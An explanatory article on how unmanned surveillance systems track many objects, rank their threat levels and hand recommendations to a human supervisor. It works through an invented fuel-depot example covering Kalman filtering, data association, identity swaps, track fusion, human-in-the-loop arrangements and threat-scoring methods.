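# How unmanned systems track and rank multiple threats for human decision-makers

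## What these systems do, from sensor to human decision

Unmanned systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that operate with no crew aboard. Armed forces and security teams use them to watch places and people, and a few of them can show more moving objects than one person can follow. Software therefore turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, estimates how dangerous each one is and gives advice to a person, who has to decide quickly and usually with incomplete information.

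### Systems, agents and decision aids

NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US standards institute, defines an unmanned system as a powered physical system that carries out assigned tasks in the physical world with no operator aboard its main components. The system may be mobile or stationary, may be one vehicle or a team, and can include the operator's control unit. For questions of human oversight, the useful definition is a broad one that includes sensors, software, radio links and operators, because the person's decision depends on all of them.

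An agent is software that observes, judges, and then advises or acts towards a goal. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) describe agents as computer entities with varying degrees of self-governance. They contrast agents with traditional automation, which follows pre-programmed rules and adapts poorly to unforeseen situations. The distinction is less clear in practice, because much tracking software runs on fixed equations but still observes, judges, and advises or acts.

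Where the agent runs affects what data it has and how it copes with a lost radio link. An agent on a drone works from that drone's own sensors and can continue when the link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. An agent at the operator's station receives whatever data the links deliver from all the vehicles. It can compare several views of the same boat, but it stops receiving a vehicle's data when that vehicle's link drops.

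A decision support system is software that gives assessments or recommendations a person can accept or reject. The agent at the operator's station is often a decision support system, but the agent that steers a drone around a radio mast is not. The label depends on the software's role, so the same ranking program stops being decision support once its output triggers an action without a person's response.

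The human operator's role is called supervisory control, which Cummings and Mitchell define in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* as monitoring a complex system and intervening from time to time through an automated agent. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) list five tasks for the operator: planning the task, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong and learning from the result. Since none of this requires constant steering, one person can divide attention among several vehicles.

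That only works if the vehicles fly themselves. Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as nested loops, with basic flight at the centre, navigation around it, and mission and sensor management on the outside. If an inner loop fails, the loops around it fail too. An operator who has to keep a drone in the air has little attention left for what its camera shows.

### Twelve objects and two minutes

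In an invented example, four unarmed drones with cameras circle a fuel depot on a river estuary, and one supervisor sits at a screen inside. The screen shows twelve moving objects: four small boats, a ferry, three vans, two people walking along the shore and two small unmanned aircraft that do not belong to the depot. Only one of the boats and one of the small aircraft are hostile, but the supervisor does not know which ones or how many.

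The nearest unknown aircraft is 2.4 kilometres away and approaching at 20 metres a second, so it will reach the fence in two minutes. The supervisor has ten seconds per object if each gets an equal share of that time, and can dismiss the object, keep watching it, or alert the guards.

Researchers build similar test scenarios. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator supervises a mixed team of unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles, with an asset to protect and several enemies at once. The depot example is simpler, and its supervisor has no weapons to direct, which keeps the focus on judgement.

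### From detection to review

The work at the depot has seven steps. The first is detection, in which software picks out something moving against the background and passes on a measurement, which is a position at a moment in time with a margin of error. Tracking then joins successive measurements into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position and motion. This requires data association, which means deciding which measurement belongs to which track. Identification gives the track a label and a probability, such as "fishing boat, 0.8".

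The system then ranks the objects through threat evaluation. It estimates how much danger each one poses to the depot and assigns it a threat level, a score or category that determines its place in the list. It then recommends an action based on that place, such as alerting the guards. The supervisor decides whether to accept the recommendation, reject it or ask for a closer look. Afterwards, someone reviews the decisions against what the objects turned out to be and corrects the settings. This review is the only step that sends information back to earlier steps, so a depot that skips it will repeat its mistakes.

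NIST describes this kind of processing as a series in which each process supplies the input for the next. An early error therefore carries through to later steps. For example, the software might swap the measurements of the hostile boat and a fishing boat when they pass close together. Both boats were detected correctly, but the hostile boat's new measurements are now added to the fishing boat's track, which shows an hour of slow drifting. The identifying step labels the hostile boat a fishing boat, the ranking step puts it tenth out of twelve, and the system recommends dismissing it. The real fishing boat is given the hostile boat's history and moves up to second place. The supervisor sees two entries that look normal but are wrong, with no sign that the errors share a cause.

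Small error rates add up along the chain. If detecting, tracking, identifying and ranking each give the right answer 95 times in 100 when their input is correct, an object has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of reaching the recommending step without a mistake. Among twelve objects, a little more than two will have at least one mistake, on average. Many of these errors will be harmless, such as a delivery van identified as a lorry, but the supervisor cannot tell from the list which ones are harmless.

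The best protection is to pass the uncertainty along with the answer, because a probability the software calculates at the third step does little good if it is lost by the fifth. NIST calls a system's internal picture of its surroundings a "world model", attaches confidence levels to its contents, and warns that it may differ from the operator's picture. A label of "fishing boat, 0.55" should look different to the supervisor from "fishing boat, 0.98". In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated drones, operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty explicitly. The study had twelve participants and concerned scheduling rather than identification, so it is weak evidence for the depot.

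### Who acts, and what happens if nobody answers

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody has a chance to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these phrases, in order, to the US weapon categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous. The phrases do not describe what the law or military policy requires of the person.

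The meaning of "in the loop" varies. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains it as human control, which also covers a person who does the work unaided. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether a person is approving a machine's proposal or doing the whole job.

Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini reproduce a finer scale with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help at level 1 to one that ignores the operator at level 10. The important boundary for the depot is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 (approval by consent), the computer carries out its suggestion only after the operator approves. At level 6 (approval by exception), it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

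The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposal and a button beside it, but they differ when the supervisor does not answer. Suppose each object takes fifteen seconds to judge, so the supervisor gets through only eight of the twelve before time runs out. Under consent, the software does nothing about the other four, even if it has correctly proposed an alert for one of them. Under exception, its proposals for those four all take effect, including any that are wrong. The choice between them therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss correct proposals or to carry out wrong ones when the supervisor cannot keep up.

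Experiments have not settled whether management by consent or management by exception works better. Cummings and Mitchell cite two studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four simulated vehicles, in which consent had clear advantages over manual control. Consent worked better than exception in one study and no differently in the other. In Cummings and Mitchell's own simulation of a strike mission, the most automated condition gave operators up to thirty seconds to veto an action before the software carried it out. Cummings and Mitchell reported signs of automation bias there, meaning that people relied on the automated advice more than its accuracy warranted.

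Cummings and Mitchell attribute the confusion partly to earlier studies, which gave a single level of automation to the whole system, from flight control up to the mission. A real system rarely has just one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In an example from Bae and colleagues, a human pilot divides a mission into tasks and checks which vehicle suits each task, so the human is in the loop for both steps. The vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves by a kind of auction and put them in order, with the human out of the loop. If new tasks turn up, the vehicles take them on while the pilot monitors, so the human is on the loop. With five steps and three possible positions for the human at each, their scheme allows 243 combinations.

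The depot's software might be set up like this:

| Step | What the software does | What the supervisor can do | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking | Finds moving objects and maintains twelve tracks | Nothing | Out of the loop |
| Identifying and ranking | Labels the objects and orders them | Correct a label or move an object up the list | On the loop |
| Recommending | Proposes an action for each object | Nothing | Out of the loop |
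| Deciding to dismiss | Removes a low-ranked object after 20 seconds | Stop the removal | On the loop, by exception |
| Deciding to alert the guards | Waits for an answer | Approve or refuse | In the loop, by consent |
| Reviewing | Keeps the record and proposes new settings | Approve or refuse the settings | In the loop, by consent |

After the track swap, the hostile boat ranks tenth, and twenty seconds later it leaves the screen unless the supervisor objects. A person must approve every alert, but the software never proposes one for this boat. The depot's managers could truthfully say that a human is in the loop for alerts even though nobody looked at the boat.

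The rules of use can also change the human's role without any change to the software, so a description of what a machine can do alone does not establish how much its users let it do. Just Security reports that the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision once the drone had found a potential target.

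### A short history

Military operators had to rank threats before drones were in use. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (2007), a review of ground-based air defence at the turn of the century, describes operators who judge approaching aircraft in real time, under severe stress, with the help of computerised decision aids. Researchers studying unmanned aircraft then turned to staffing. Cummings and Mitchell, writing when a single drone still needed many operators, asked what would happen if one operator had to handle four drones. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also studied how one operator could handle several drones, and said more research was needed on fleets of mixed types. By 2010, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini expected future battlefields to hold hundreds of unmanned vehicles,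 and suggested monitoring them with methods borrowed from call centres.

Machine learning then changed the start of the chain, because software trained on examples can pick out vehicles and people in drone video. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven for this task in 2017, and by the time of Operation Spiderweb small quadcopters carried computer vision on board. The US military is still creating institutions for such systems. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on new guidance from the officials responsible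 for setting up the command.

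## Tracking many objects at once

Each camera frame gives the tracking software a new batch of detections. A single detection has no history, while a track combines detections over time to give an estimate such as "1,016 metres from the jetty, approaching at 5 metres a second, accurate to about 5 metres". Tracking an object is separate from identifying it. The software can precisely track a boat it cannot identify, as often happens at night, and it can identify a boat from one clear photograph without having tracked it.

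The supervisor at the fuel depot relies on tracks to know what each object is as well as where it is. If a drone gets a clear view of a boat at noon and labels it a fishing boat, that label still applies to the track at 12:10 only if the track has followed the same boat the whole time.

### Predicting and correcting

Many trackers update positions with a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first predicts where the object should be, usually by assuming it kept its speed and direction. This prediction is less certain than the estimate it came from, because the object may have turned or slowed. The filter then corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the new measurement. How far it moves depends on the variances of the prediction and the measurement. A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical error.

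Suppose the filter predicts that a boat is 1,000 metres from the jetty, with a variance of 100 (a typical error of 10 metres). The camera then measures 1,020 metres, with a variance of 25 (a typical error of 5 metres). The gain, which is the share of the 20-metre gap that the filter closes, is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 1,016 metres, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20. The estimate is nearer the measurement because the measurement was more precise than the prediction, and its variance is lower than either of theirs because it combines both.

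The variance calculation does not use the measured position. A measurement of 1,200 metres would have given an estimate of 1,160 metres with the same variance of 20, even if it came from a different boat. The filter can therefore report high confidence in a wrong position, so the software has to match each measurement to a boat before using it.

Working trackers apply the same arithmetic to more numbers. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, Ahmed and Frémont (2026) simulated three drones and a surface vessel following five floating containers. Each track has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and a table of variances and covariances replaces the single variance.

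### Matching measurements to tracks

Data association is trivial when there is one object and hardly any false detections. It gets harder when two boats are close together. For example, the software might predict boats at 0 and 10 metres along the channel, and the camera might then measure boats at 6 and 17 metres.

A simple rule matches the closest pair first. Here, that pair is the track at 10 and the measurement at 6, with a squared error of 16. This leaves the track at 0 to be matched with the measurement at 17, which adds a squared error of 289, for a total of 305. The best joint assignment matches 0 with 6 and 10 with 17, for a total of only 36 + 49 = 85. In this assignment, both boats have moved forward by similar amounts.

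Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical, because twelve tracks and twelve measurements can pair up in 479 million ways. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best total without trying them all.

Trackers also use a gate, which rejects a match if the measurement is too far from the prediction, given the uncertainty in both. The software divides the squared distance between them by their combined variance and rejects the match if the result exceeds a limit. With a combined variance of 25 and a limit of 9 (three standard deviations), the match between the track at 0 and the measurement at 17 scores 11.6 and is rejected. The closest-first rule then makes a different mistake, because the track at 0 gets no measurement and the measurement at 17 starts a new track. The supervisor sees three boats when there are only two.

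### Keeping more than one answer open

These rules produce a single assignment at every frame. Joint probabilistic data association instead updates each track with a weighted average of all the measurements that might belong to it, as the tutorial *State Estimation* (2026) explains. If the combined variance in the two-boat example is 100, the better assignment has a probability of about 75% and the swapped one 25%, assuming no missed or false detections. The method then updates the first track with 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 17 = 8.75 metres and the second with 14.25 metres.

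The measurements were 11 metres apart, but the averages are only 5.5 metres apart. If this continues, the tracks of two neighbouring boats can merge, which is called coalescence. The exact calculation also adds up every joint assignment, and *An efficient, variational approximation of the best fitting multi-Bernoulli filter* (2014) notes that the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of targets. Practical versions therefore approximate the sum.

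Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete histories and postpones the choice between them. After two boats cross, it can hold one history in which they passed each other and another in which both turned back, until later measurements favour one. If every frame leaves two possibilities open, there are 1,024 histories after ten frames, so the software has to discard unlikely ones and may discard the right one. *Radar networks* (2020), a review, reports that the work grows at least with the square of the product of tracks and measurements, so doubling both multiplies that minimum by sixteen. It also reports that joint probabilistic association needs less computing time and memory. With multiple-hypothesis tracking, the supervisor may see a boat's displayed history change when a different hypothesis becomes the most likely.

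Random-finite-set filters treat all the objects in a scene as one set with an unknown number of members. They estimate the number and positions of the objects, and handle arrivals, departures and false alarms in the same calculation. According to *Jointly-Optimized Searching and Tracking with Random Finite Sets* (2023), the simpler versions skip data association. However, these versions do not naturally keep separate tracks. The supervisor could learn from such a filter that there are four boats in the channel, but not which one the guards checked at noon.

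Labelled versions solve this by giving each object a lasting label, but they reintroduce the association problem, and the computation they need grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of measurements. Hill, Thomas and Larson (2021), in *Autonomous Situational Awareness for UAS Swarms*, used a labelled filter to follow four simulated aircraft and five targets among many false measurements. They found the computation burdensome on consumer hardware beyond five aircraft and targets. The same processor was also planning routes and simulating flight, so this figure is not the limit of the filter alone.

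The difficulty of tracking objects often depends more on the distance between them than on their number. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) explains that gating and clustering split a large scene into small, independent problems when the objects are well spaced. If the depot's twelve objects form six pairs that are far apart, the software has to compare only two ways of matching detections to objects in each pair, or twelve in all. Twelve boats leaving a harbour together are harder to track because they are too close to one another to be split up this way.

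### Missed detections and false tracks

When the camera misses an object, the filter keeps predicting without correcting, and the uncertainty grows. Suppose each prediction in the Kalman example adds 80 to the variance, raising it from 20 to 100, and each correction brings it back to 20. If the boat goes behind the ferry for twenty steps, the variance reaches 1,620, which means a typical error of about 40 metres. A gate of three standard deviations widens from about 34 metres on each side to 122 metres. Other boats may fall inside it, so a missed detection can lead to a swapped identity.

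The software also needs a rule for when to drop a lost track. If it drops the track too early, it will treat the boat as a new object with no history when the boat comes out from behind the ferry. If it waits too long, it may add measurements from another passing object to the old track. Ahmed and Frémont's system removes a track after a time limit, or earlier if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

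False tracks start when the detector mistakes something like glare or a wake for an object. The usual remedy is to wait for several detections before showing a track. If glare triggers the detector in one frame out of ten and the frames are independent, the chance of three false detections in a row is one in a thousand. But frames are rarely independent, since glare can last for seconds, and waiting also delays the tracks of real boats. In Ahmed and Frémont's nine-minute simulation, which had only five containers, the system discarded more than 2,000 short-lived candidate tracks.

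### Combining tracks from several vehicles

Two drones that see the same boat from different angles can combine their estimates into a better one. If their errors are independent, the software adds the precisions of the two estimates (one divided by the variance), so two estimates with a variance of 20 combine into one with a variance of 10.

Errors arise when the estimates share information. Suppose one drone sends its estimate (1,016 metres, variance 20) to a second drone, which sends it back, and the first drone treats it as new evidence. The variance falls to 10, although there has been no new measurement of the boat. Once the estimate has been counted ten times, the variance is 2. Suppose a new measurement then differs from the estimate by 20 metres and has a variance of 25. With the correct variance of 20, the estimate moves 8.9 metres towards the measurement, but with the false variance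 of 2, it moves only 1.5 metres. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) calls this the overconfidence problem, in which a variance that is too small prevents later evidence from correcting the estimate.

The exact solution is to remove the shared information once before combining the estimates. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) describes this as infeasible in practice, partly because the drones would have to send each other so much detail about their filters at every exchange. Many systems instead use covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the two precisions rather than adding them as the simple method does. Combining two copies of an estimate with a variance of 20 then still gives a variance of 20, however often the drones exchange them.

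Covariance intersection still improves the estimate when drones observe from different viewpoints. Suppose one drone measures the boat's east-west position with a variance of 4 and its north-south position with a variance of 100, and another drone has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is 7.7 in each direction. Adding the precisions would give 3.8, which is correct if the drones' errors are independent. Covariance intersection therefore wastes some information to protect against double counting.

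Covariance intersection does not protect against an error that all the drones share. Ahmed and Frémont used it and reported a median position error of 3.5 metres for the combined tracks. Their reported uncertainty works out to only about 0.4 metres in each direction, if it is spread evenly. Their detections had median errors of 2.2 to 4.7 metres, depending on the container, but the middle half of the errors typically spanned only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. This looks like a steady offset that the variance does not include, perhaps from the way the cameras measure depth. A depot should check the reported uncertainty against errors measured at known positions before relying on it.

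Lost communication links cause a similar gap between what the system reports and what is true. *Distributed State Estimation for Vision-Based Cooperative Slung Load Transportation in GPS-Denied Environments* (2026) tested a 20-second loss of all links between drones carrying a load together. Uncertainty rose during the outage and shrank quickly once the links returned. Those drones could still take their own measurements, whereas a surveillance drone that cannot see the boat has only predictions. In the target-tracking simulations in *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), robots that did not adapt to a loss of communication regained contact near the end but gave no useful estimate of the target during the mission.

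When a communication link is restored, the first reports to arrive may be old. A boat moving at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres in 20 seconds, so the software has to use the time a measurement was taken, not the time it arrived. *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network* (2019) proposes increasing a track's variance to reflect periods of missed detections before combining the track with others.

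### How identities get swapped

Trackers usually make identity errors when objects pass close together or disappear for a while. In drone video, vehicles are small and look alike, and bridges, trees and buildings often hide them. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes how a tracker may give a reappearing vehicle a new identity. The supervisor can see that such a track is new, but a swap between two existing tracks, like the earlier one between the hostile boat and the fishing boat, is harder to notice because both tracks keep their numbers.

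A single Kalman filter works poorly when a target is out of sight for long. A boat that passes behind a ferry may come out at either end, but the filter can represent only one position with a growing margin of error. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), in which four real drones followed a runner, lists this among its limitations. A second viewpoint can help. In the simulation platform *AirSimAG* (2026), a ground vehicle kept following a target that passed under a bridge, where the drone couldn't see it.

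Software can also use appearance to reconnect a track after a gap, if it has stored what the object looked like. *FusionTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of memory to a basic multi-drone tracker, and the tracker's score for keeping identities across views rose from 23.1 to 71.5 out of 100.

But a wrong match can enter the memory, change the stored appearance and make later wrong matches more likely, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmniGlimpse*. Their system uses recent images to suggest matches, but after an initial period it updates the long-term memory only with images that pass a separate check. On two video datasets of people, this improved identity scores within views by 9 and 20 points over the best comparable method. The system needed a person or another program to mark each target once in every view.

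### Recent results with several drones

The choice of score affects how serious a swap appears. MOTA, a common accuracy score, starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false detections and identity switches as a percentage of all true appearances, counting each object once per frame. IDF1 measures how consistently each object keeps the same identity. Suppose two boats are visible for 1,000 frames each, and the tracker swaps them halfway through and makes no other mistakes. MOTA is 99.9%, because of two switches in 2,000 appearances. IDF1 is 50%, because each track follows the right boat for only half the time. IDF1 is more useful for a supervisor who depends on a track's history.

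| Test | Cameras and objects | IDF1 within one view | Linking objects across views |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) | One drone, vehicles | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Three to five drones, city traffic | 92.0% | 75.2% (IDF1 across views) |
| Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Appearance* | Up to five drones and two ground cameras, 10 to 28 people | 74.4% | 65.7% (balance of precision and recall) |
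| Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *CARNet* | Two drones, street traffic | Not tested | 56.7% precision, 49.2% recall |
| Ahmed and Frémont | Three simulated drones, five containers | 100% | Not reported |

The rows come from different videos, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. In both tests that measured the two tasks, methods scored lower at linking objects across views than at following them within one view. Li and colleagues flew their drones at 30 to 100 metres in varied weather and light, including at night, but removed footage with poor lighting, heavy blur or too few targets. Their 92.0% may therefore overstate how well a drone would do at night in poor conditions. Two older methods scored slightly higher than Li and colleagues' method within one view, so the newer method's advantage is in linking objects across views.

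Wu and colleagues set a harder test by training on five scenes and testing on five others, with different people and moving cameras. However, their system was slow, taking 136 seconds to process a 500-frame sequence from five cameras. At 30 frames a second, the sequence lasts about 17 seconds, so processing took eight times as long as the video. At that rate, video from the depot's two minutes of warning would take about sixteen minutes to process.

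The *CARNet* results are a reason for caution about adding drones. More than four in ten of the links *CARNet* made between the two views were wrong, and it missed about half of the true ones. It used single pairs of images, so motion over time might improve the result. The researchers also compared eight other ways of combining two views to recognise an object's type, and six did worse than a single drone. The researchers explain that a wrong link mixes evidence from two different vehicles, which later steps cannot correct. *CARNet* improved on the single drone by only 1.8 percentage points, and it cannot recover an object that the detector missed.

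Ahmed and Frémont's perfect score comes from an easy scene with few objects and no real sea. SORT, a widely used tracker that matches boxes in the flat image, made 46 identity switches in the same scene. Another established method matches positions in three dimensions and made none, which suggests much of the gain came from measuring depth.

### What the supervisor needs to know about a track

The supervisor needs to know the time since a track's last measurement, which shows whether the position is observed or only predicted, and the time since the track began, which shows how much history there is. A track that starts in the middle of the channel may be a boat that the system had already tracked under another number.

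Uncertainty about an object's position matters most when it is large compared with the distance to other objects. A typical error of 40 metres is harmless if the nearest boat is a kilometre away, but it makes two boats 30 metres apart impossible to distinguish by position. The supervisor also needs to know which drones contributed to the estimate and whether any has lost its link, because agreement between drones is weak evidence if they are repeating the same measurement.

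The software should also adjust each track's label for a possible swap. Suppose one track has a 0.9 probability of being a fishing boat and another has 0.1. The boats cross, and the software estimates a 75% probability that it matched them correctly afterwards. The first track's probability should fall to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the second's should rise to 0.30. If the software keeps the old figures, it will base each threat level on evidence that may belong to the other boat. It should record when the crossing happened and the probability that the match was correct. One clear look at either boat can then settle both labels, and the supervisor should ask for it before dismissing either track.

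## What a threat level measures and how targets are ranked

Once the depot's software has a track for each object, it ranks the objects by threat level, which is usually a number between 0 and 1 or a category such as low, medium or high. The number has no agreed unit. A threat level of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance that the object is hostile, the potential for a lot of damage, very little time left, or a higher score than most other objects.

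### Four quantities behind one number

The probability that an object is hostile depends on the evidence about it. The harm it could do depends on what it carries and what it can reach. The time left before it could do that harm sets a deadline for the supervisor. The decision about where to place it in the queue for attention should account for all three, along with how long each check takes.

The same two objects can rank differently depending on which of these quantities is used. For example, a small aircraft might have a 60% chance of being hostile and be 40 seconds away, but carry only a camera, so its possible harm rates 5 out of 100. A boat might have only a 10% chance of being hostile and be five minutes away, but be able to set a fuel tank on fire, which rates 90. The aircraft is more likely to be hostile and will arrive sooner, but the boat has the higher expected harm (probability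 times harm), at 9 against 3.

The supervisor should still check the aircraft first. If each check takes 30 seconds, starting with the boat means the aircraft check ends 20 seconds after the aircraft arrives. Starting with the aircraft leaves time for both. A single score can't show both that the boat is more dangerous and that it can wait.

Some systems assess hostility before they rank threats. In the air-defence system that Roux and van Vuuren describe in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, separate software first classifies each aircraft. Only aircraft classed as hostile or unknown go on to threat evaluation, which treats them all as threats. An unknown aircraft can therefore rank first because it is close, even without evidence that it is hostile.

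### Capability, intent and proximity

Roux and van Vuuren divide the evidence into capability, which is an object's ability to do damage, and intent, which is the will to do it. They count proximity as part of capability, but Hammond (2017) treats it as a third category in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence science agency on protecting ships. Capability is fairly easy to assess once the software has identified the object, since each type of boat has a known speed and load capacity.

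Proximity depends mostly on geometry. Hammond calculates a "time before hit" by adding two times. The first is the time an object needs to reach its closest point of approach, which is the nearest it will come if it keeps its course and speed. The second is the time it would then need to turn and cover the remaining distance. If a boat moving at 10 metres a second is 600 metres from its closest point of approach, and that point is 200 metres from the jetty, its time before hit is 60 + 20 = 80 seconds.

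That figure is easy to mistake for the least time available. A boat that turned towards the jetty immediately would travel 632 metres in a straight line and arrive in 63 seconds, or sooner if it sped up. In *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) call the usual assumption of constant speed unrealistic and recalculate an object's speed as it moves. Even an accurate arrival time does not distinguish an attacker from a ferry on the same course.

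Intent is harder to assess because no sensor can measure what someone plans to do. Software has to infer it from behaviour such as heading, speed, altitude, radar emissions and attempts to avoid detection. All of these can have innocent explanations. A boat heading straight for a jetty, for example, may be delivering supplies. The value of such evidence depends on how much more often hostile objects behave this way than harmless ones do. If 80% of hostile boats and 40% of harmless boats head straight for the jetty, a direct course only doubles the odds that a boat is hostile.

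Roux and van Vuuren explain that inferring intent is harder than tracking because a tracker can ignore measurements far from an object's predicted position, while evidence about intent may come from anywhere and be of almost any kind. A boat's visit last Tuesday, or a report of a boat stolen in another town, may reveal more about intent than the boat's current speed. There is also no reliable model of why people act as they do, so analysts could disagree about intent even with complete evidence.

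Systems often infer intent from motion as a shortcut. Naeem and colleagues give an object a higher intent value if it is heading for a protected site and will arrive sooner. This is reasonable on its own, but a system that also scores proximity counts the same speed and distance twice. The supervisor sees high values for both proximity and intent, which look like independent evidence but come from the same track.

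Experienced people use a wider range of evidence. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* reports on studies of US Navy air-defence personnel, who drew on 18 cues but usually used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its reply to an electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar signature.

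The participants seemed to guess an aircraft's type and then compare its behaviour with what they expected of that type. They gave higher threat ratings to aircraft that fit those expectations less well. A single unexpected value for an important cue could change the rating, but Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants abandoned their first guess. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation that made the data fit. Their ratings therefore partly measured how odd an aircraft looked for its supposed type, which is different from the probability that it was hostile.

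### How software combines the evidence

The main scoring methods differ in what they need and in how much a person can check.

| Method | What it needs | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | Cut-off values and a yes or no for each condition | Which rule applied, and to which measurement |
| Weighted sum | A common scale and a weight for each ingredient | The arithmetic, and the reason for each weight if someone recorded it |
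| Fuzzy rules | Definitions of words such as "close", and rules from experts | Each written rule, but the combined effect is harder to follow |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for each combination of linked factors | Each probability and its effect on the result |
| Trained neural network | Many examples with known answers | Inputs, outputs and test errors, but not a readable chain of reasons |

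A threshold rule might assign a high threat level to any boat within 500 metres that does not answer the radio. Anyone can check such a rule, but it gives a silent boat at 499 metres a high level and one at 501 metres a low level, even if the tracker's typical error is 5 metres. Hammond objects that these rules need definite answers, while sensor data are uncertain and often incomplete.

A weighted sum avoids the sudden jump by multiplying each ingredient by a weight and adding the results. However, a high value for one ingredient can make up for the absence of another. A man on the shore who shouts threats at the guards might score 1 for proximity, 1 for intent and 0 for capability. With equal weights, his threat level is 0.67. Multiplying the three values would give him 0, but a mistaken zero for one ingredient would then give a dangerous object a threat level of 0 too.

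Adding points in proportion to each measurement also differs from how experts judge threats. In the model that Liebhaber and Feher built from their participants' judgements, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 to an aircraft's threat rating, while twice that speed adds 1.8, or nine times as much.

Fuzzy rules let an object belong partly to several categories. A boat at 450 metres might be 0.7 "close" and 0.3 "medium". If close boats have a threat level of 0.9 and medium ones 0.5, this boat gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and moving a few metres changes the result only slightly. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes an air-defence simulation with 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote a small set from intuition and expert judgement, tuned it in simulation and let the software fill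 in the rest. A reviewer can read the rules Das wrote, but nobody considered most of the combinations individually.

A Bayesian network links factors by conditional probabilities. In a small example from Hammond, an object has a 90% chance of being capable of harm. A capable object has a 70% chance of hostile intent, and an incapable one 20%. An object with both capability and intent is certain to be a threat, while the chance is 10% with capability alone and 20% with intent alone. Adding the probabilities of a threat across the possible combinations gives a 66.1% probability that the object is a threat.

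A reviewer can change any of these numbers and see how the result changes. If the chance that a capable object has hostile intent were 50% instead of 70%, the result would fall to about 50%. It is hard to know which figure is right, because few organisations have enough cases to measure it.

Hammond prefers evidential networks, which can leave some belief unassigned. An officer might think there is a 70% to 90% chance that an aircraft with an active fire-control radar will fire. The network then assigns 0.7 to firing and 0.1 to not firing, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. An ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either balanced evidence or no evidence, and evidential networks distinguish the two. The mathematics is more complicated, however, so fewer supervisors will be able to check it.

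### How a change of weights reverses the order

Object A has a score of 0.9 for proximity and 0.2 for intent. Object B has 0.4 for proximity and 0.8 for intent. A weighted sum can put either one first:

| Weights (proximity, intent) | Object A | Object B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.56 | A |

The order changes when the weight on proximity passes about 0.545. Few people could justify a weight of 0.55 over 0.54, but that difference decides which object ranks first. The two objects are best treated as tied, especially since the intent scores are estimates.

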